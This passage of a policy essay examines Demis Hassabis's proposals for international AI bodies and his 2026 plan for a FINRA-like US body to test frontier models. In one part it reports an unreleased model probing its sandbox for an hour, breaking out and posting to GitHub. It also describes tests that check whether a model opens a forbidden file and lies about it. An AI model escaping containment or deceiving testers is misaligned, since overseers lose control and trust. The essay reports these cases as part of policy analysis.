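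So it matters who can join. CERN's founders were all in Western Europe apart from Yugoslavia, and in 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival institute at Dubna. Having two physics laboratories did no harm, but if governments split into two blocs with an AGI laboratory each, the race would continue.

One reply is to build something new without the companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution that would work on trustworthy AI, with world-class resources and freedom over its research. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also called for a CERN for AI. Such a public laboratory wouldn't need Google to give up its models, but it would do little about the race, since the companies would carry on. It is also closer to what Hassabis wanted in 2023 than to what he wants now.

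On the 2024 podcast, Hassabis suggested another way to limit what countries must share. Countries would cooperate to find safe designs for AGI, and then different countries and people could have their own systems. That way, they would not all have to agree on the values of a single machine. This only works if researchers can show that a design is safe and the design stays safe when its new owners modify it.

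No international body does this job today. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Chatham House noted that no single coordinated global institution was promoting or researching safer AI. Nobody has since started a joint project to build AGI.

### Inspectors

The IAEA's inspections depend on the physical properties of nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal it, monitor it with cameras, and take swabs to check for traces of undeclared material. They aim to notice in time if about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. An AI equivalent of the IAEA would look for dangerous projects before they were finished.

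Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, then both at Chatham House, argued against copying this system in *Nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). Inspectors can trace and measure nuclear material but not software. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a drive the size of a phone. Copying them leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the inventory finds nothing missing.

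The best reply is to count chips instead. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised processors, which only a few companies can make, and they sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Yonadav Shavit worked out an inspection scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would record enough about each training run to prove how those weights were produced, and inspectors would check the record against snapshots from a sample of chips. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

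Chips are still a poor substitute for uranium as something to inspect, for two reasons. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors could catch a dangerous project under way but could do little about stolen or published weights. The number of chips needed for a given ability also keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't shrink in the same way. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, and inspectors would have to watch many more buildings.

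Chip inspections could probably gain a few years. That might be enough for Hassabis, who wants special arrangements only for the final steps to AGI.

The politics of an AI inspectorate may be harder than the engineering. The IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI inspectorate would have to focus on the countries that lead the field, since the most dangerous projects are likely to be there. Hassabis also wants it to deal with the unsafe projects it finds. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four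 years later.

The closest existing equivalent is a network of government AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. Its members compare ways of testing models and have run joint tests. This is useful groundwork because inspectors need to know what to test for. But neither the network nor any other international body has the right to enter a data centre or demand a model.

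### A "technical UN"

Hassabis has said least about the body that would decide how the world uses AGI. He told the Stanford audience that it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit, and he wants people outside the technology industry to help decide what happens next. In February 2025 he told Axios that people affected by a technology should have a say in how it is deployed.

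The real UN shows how difficult this would be. Every country has a vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions are mostly non-binding. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. A technical UN would face the same choice. If every country had an equal vote, countries without frontier models would hold most of the votes, and the few countries with them could ignore the result. Giving the leading countries vetoes would mean they were deciding for everyone else.

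For now, the world has forums for discussing AI governance. When the General Assembly created its scientific panel, it also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, which can discuss rules but can't impose them. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented the proposal and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organization is aimed largely at developing countries that want access to the technology, so it resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative in the paper by Ho and colleagues more than anything on Hassabis's list. None of these bodies can decide how a company or a government uses a frontier model.

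### What he asks for now

Hassabis has doubted for some time that governments would create any of these bodies. In February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, he told Axios that the world seemed to be cooperating less and that this "doesn't bode well". That June he said international cooperation was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief*.

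He has asked for less in 2026. At Davos in January, he and Dario Amodei stressed the need to cooperate on safety standards, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. At the India summit in February, he called for urgent research into AI's threats and for smart regulation. Sam Altman went further there, saying the world might need something like the IAEA for AI. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

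At the G7 in June, Hassabis and Amodei called for a coalition led by the United States, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. In his July essay, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body as a "starting point" for shared international standards but didn't mention CERN, the IAEA or the UN. He kept pressing for independent oversight after stepping down as chief executive in August, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026).

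Hassabis hasn't renounced his older plan, but he no longer seems to expect it to happen. At Stanford in May, he said he would have built a CERN for AGI if he had a magic wand. The proposed standards body would do part of the job he had intended for an IAEA-like body, since it would test models and could coordinate a slowdown. In place of a technical UN, he now only hopes that the international community will reach a consensus.

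This is a sensible response to an American government that rejects global bodies, but it abandons his position of February 2025, when he told Axios that the rules had "to be international" because otherwise nations would compete. A coalition led by the United States includes only one side of the competition that worries him most. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* objects that it's unclear why China would heed an American standards body. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe, by contrast, will have to follow the American lead.

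The IAEA's history gives some support to Hassabis's case. President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined because it also wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. China might likewise accept AI rules that came from the US if it feared the same accidents and terrorists. But the agency took four years to set up, and the treaty behind most of its inspections didn't open for signature until 1968. That may be too slow for AGI, which Hassabis thinks is only a few years away.

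## His 2026 proposal for a US-led body to test frontier models

Hassabis published his plan for a standards body on 14 July 2026, when the US government was dealing with frontier models case by case. In June President Trump had signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of such models. IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026) described the order as part of a wider turn towards regulation. The order outlined a voluntary review system, but the same month the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled them. According to Axios, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, and released it to everyone else in July after tests with the Commerce Department. Both companies thought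 the government had overreacted, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months briefing the administration, European officials and the heads of rival labs on his plan. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, had already proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had adopted the structure in a policy paper in June, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

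### From benchmark to release

In his essay, Hassabis proposes that the United States set up the body under federal oversight, with most of the money coming from industry. It would need substantial funding to hire top researchers and run large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which Hassabis expects to spare start-ups and universities.

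Suppose a lab wants to release a new model on 31 March. The model scores above the thresholds, so the lab becomes a "Frontier Lab", a title Hassabis thinks companies would be proud of. The body encourages the lab to publish a model card, guard its systems against intruders, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. On 1 March the lab gives the body access to the model.

The body's staff would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They would also look for deception and attempts to bypass safety measures. For instance, they might give the model a task that would be easier if it opened a forbidden file, then check whether it opens the file and whether it lies about doing so. Hassabis also wants them to check that the model adds a digital watermark to images it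 makes and reasons in words that people can read.

Suppose the tests show that the model gives a novice dangerously good help with growing a pathogen. While the system is voluntary, the lab can fix the model, postpone its release, or ignore the result and release it on 31 March. Once the body has shown that its tests are "effective and robust", passing them becomes a condition of deployment in the United States, so the lab can't release the model there until it passes. If someone finds a critical weakness after release, the lab works with the body to deal with it. The lab can do this for a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights, it can't repair other people's copies.

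The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, because models soon reach top scores on a fixed set of questions. Labs would help write the early tests because they know the models best, but they could also train a model to do well on questions they have seen. Hassabis therefore wants the body to learn to write its own tests and keep them from the labs.

Under Hassabis's proposal, labs would have to allow a review of "up to 30 days", so a shorter review would also comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the period as at least 30 days. That rule would be stricter and probably better, since it takes time to test how an agent behaves on long tasks.

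The thresholds could cause more trouble, because Hassabis wants the body to keep moving them as AI improves. If it raised them every time the frontier advanced, a model that needed testing in 2026 could be exempt by 2028 despite being just as good at breaking into networks. Yet he expects open models to have today's cyber capabilities within 18 months and considers that a serious danger. The body could instead set a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability, but it would then have more models to test every year, including some from the start-ups he wants to spare.

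A model can also do harm before anyone plans to release it. In July OpenAI described an unreleased model running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. One of its instructions was to post a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Kahn reports that the model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then broke out and posted the result. A review shortly before release would have come too late. Thomas would require models to pass safety evaluations even if only the developer's staff used them. Hassabis's proposal seems to need this requirement if he is worried about AI systems that improve themselves, since a lab would probably use such a system for its own research before selling it.

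If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs. Hassabis doesn't explain who would make that decision, or how the labs would know their rivals had complied. Testing a finished model reveals little about how fast its developer is training the next one. An agreement to hold back products could break antitrust law, so Thomas wants Congress to make an exception for cooperation on safety.

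### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block models from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the pathogen example, Amodei's agency could stop the release on 31 March, while Hassabis's body could only advise against it unless its tests had already become mandatory.

Thomas makes the best arguments for Hassabis's structure. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. American presidents can also now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so they could influence which models an agency blocked, but a private board would be harder for them to purge.

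Both arguments support a private body, but neither is a reason for it to start without any power, because well-paid private staff could run the tests while a government agency blocked the models that failed. The main reason to delay the power to block models is that nobody yet knows how well the tests work. If they are poor, an agency with the powers Amodei proposes could block safe models and approve dangerous ones.

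Hassabis's plan won praise from people who rarely agree. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had generally opposed anything that looked like licensing, but thought a FINRA for AI would be better than direct government regulation of frontier models.

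But Clark and Sacks can't both get what they want, because Clark's company wants the government to be able to block a model, and Sacks supports the plan as a way to avoid that. Within days, Sacks partly blamed the success of a new Chinese model on Americans who had pushed for government approval of AI, according to Claims Journal. There was broad agreement that outsiders should test frontier models, but much less agreement on what should happen when a model fails.

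### Who pays the testers

Critics of industry funding can point to FINRA's record. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", as a warning to investors, it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label, according to Kahn. SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, and one year is a short trial. But FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has also said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

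An AI body could depend on the companies it judged even more than FINRA does. FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 firms, so it can risk angering any one of them. If five labs funded the AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of the board to be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He made no such commitment in the essay. FINRA already has an independent majority, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and it still attracts these complaints. Thomas thinks the board needs people with political sense and a talent for adversarial oversight more than it needs eminent academics. He would also require each new independent member to win the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents.

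His funding plan is more promising. A compulsory levy on companies that supply computing power would replace direct payments from the labs, so no lab could threaten to stop paying. Google would still have financial influence, since it both builds models and rents out computing power, but it couldn't withhold the money.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares labs that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that AI companies' money pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". This would improve on Hassabis's plan, in which labs help pay for the body and design its first tests. It also looks affordable, because writing a standard costs far less than the computers needed to test models against it.

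Large labs might also benefit because, as Axios points out, they already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while smaller rivals would struggle. Hassabis's exemption protects a start-up only until it builds a frontier model, which is when it becomes a serious competitor to Google.

### When testing would become mandatory

Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but said that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, according to Kahn. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards. Hassabis had already suggested using outside auditors, but his roadmap is much vaguer than the one Bengio wanted. Hassabis gives a condition for making the tests mandatory, but he sets no deadline and doesn't say who would decide when the tests have met it.

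Caution is reasonable because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Results carry uncertainty that testers often don't report, and a certificate soon goes out of date if the system keeps changing. But under Hassabis's plan labs would advise on the tests, and those that want to avoid mandatory testing have an interest in finding the tests not quite ready.

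Thomas suggests remedying this kind of delay by having a government supervisor ask the body for a rule by a fixed date, and write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one. The companies would have a reason to hurry, since they would rather write the rule themselves. The supervisor could set a date for mandatory testing in the same way. This would take an act of Congress, however, because under American law a private body's rules can't bind companies without government approval.

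Mandatory tests would give the body some leverage over foreign companies. ITPro notes that access to the American market is the only reason Hassabis gives for these companies to submit to testing. That could still be a strong reason, and other countries might come to rely on the body's decisions, as many drug regulators rely on those of the US Food and Drug Administration. Thomas would enforce mandatory testing through American cloud companies, which could host a foreign model only if it had passed. This would restrict businesses more effectively than individuals, who could still download an open model and run it themselves.

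Rules about access to the American market can't constrain a government that builds a model for its own use. Kahn points out that a country developing a military model wouldn't care about selling it in the United States, and that such a model could still cause a catastrophe. Hassabis's only answer in his essay is the hope that the world will agree on how to manage the worst risks. An inspectorate like the IAEA was supposed to deal with such projects, and the standards body can't do that job.

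### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's timetable looked realistic for a few days in July. Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the report, republished by Claims Journal, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Hassabis planned to lobby in Washington the following week.

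The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor. It has more experience than any other agency of overseeing bodies like FINRA, but it lacks the expertise to judge a model's cyber or biological dangers. The federal government's main source of such expertise is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose director resigned that month after about three months in the job.

The plan then stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

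Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, its standards would cover pre-release tests, reports of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody has explained how the authority would enforce them.

Without a government supervisor, the Authority is mostly unlike FINRA. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, and the SEC can change FINRA's rules. A lab that disliked the Authority's verdict could ignore it or leave. Meta and Musk's SpaceX, which also build large models, are not among the three founders. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

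The Authority could still do some good. If the labs used the same tests and reported incidents in the same way, outsiders could compare them, and a later law could build on standards that already worked. Thomas suggested starting with a voluntary agreement among developers while Congress worked on a law. Unlike the companies' plan, his version would have the president sponsor the agreement, which would protect the companies from antitrust claims, and would have the government buy AI only from companies that met the standards.

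Hassabis had told Axios in July that the body should take "months" to set up and ideally be running "before year-end". The companies were aiming for a launch at the end of the year or in early 2027, and had not announced one by early December. Hassabis's role in the Authority is unclear. Its design resembles his proposal, but he stopped running Google DeepMind seven weeks before the plan became public.

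The delay is risky by his own estimates. If the Authority opens in February 2027 and needs a year of quarterly updates to show that its tests work, mandatory testing could start in February 2028 at the earliest, and only if Congress has passed a law by then. The 18 months in which he expected open models to acquire dangerous capabilities would have ended in January 2028, and the earliest date in his AGI forecast would be only eight months away.

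### What kind of regulation he wants

Hassabis has called for regulation for some time, usually with qualifications. In June 2025 he called for "smart" and "adaptable" regulation, according to Geo News. At the India summit in February 2026, he said it should target "the real risks", in a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline. In October he told a summit in Dublin that governments needed to balance regulating AI with seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). On 1 December he backed a statement on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and said that human oversight and evolving safety standards were vital, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

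These remarks fit his call for mandatory testing reasonably well. Someone could think a bad rule is worse than no rule and still want frontier labs to have to pass a test, as long as the test works. In Hassabis's plan, the body would try out its tests before they became compulsory, revise them often and apply them to only a few models. A test that measured the wrong thing could do harm, because a dangerous model could pass it and look safe.

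But Hassabis commits himself to very little by talking of balance until he applies it to a particular law, and caution about bad rules is a weak reason not to set a date for the mandatory phase. Voluntary rules can fail too, as they arguably did when Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. A law could have required Google to publish the card by the day of release.
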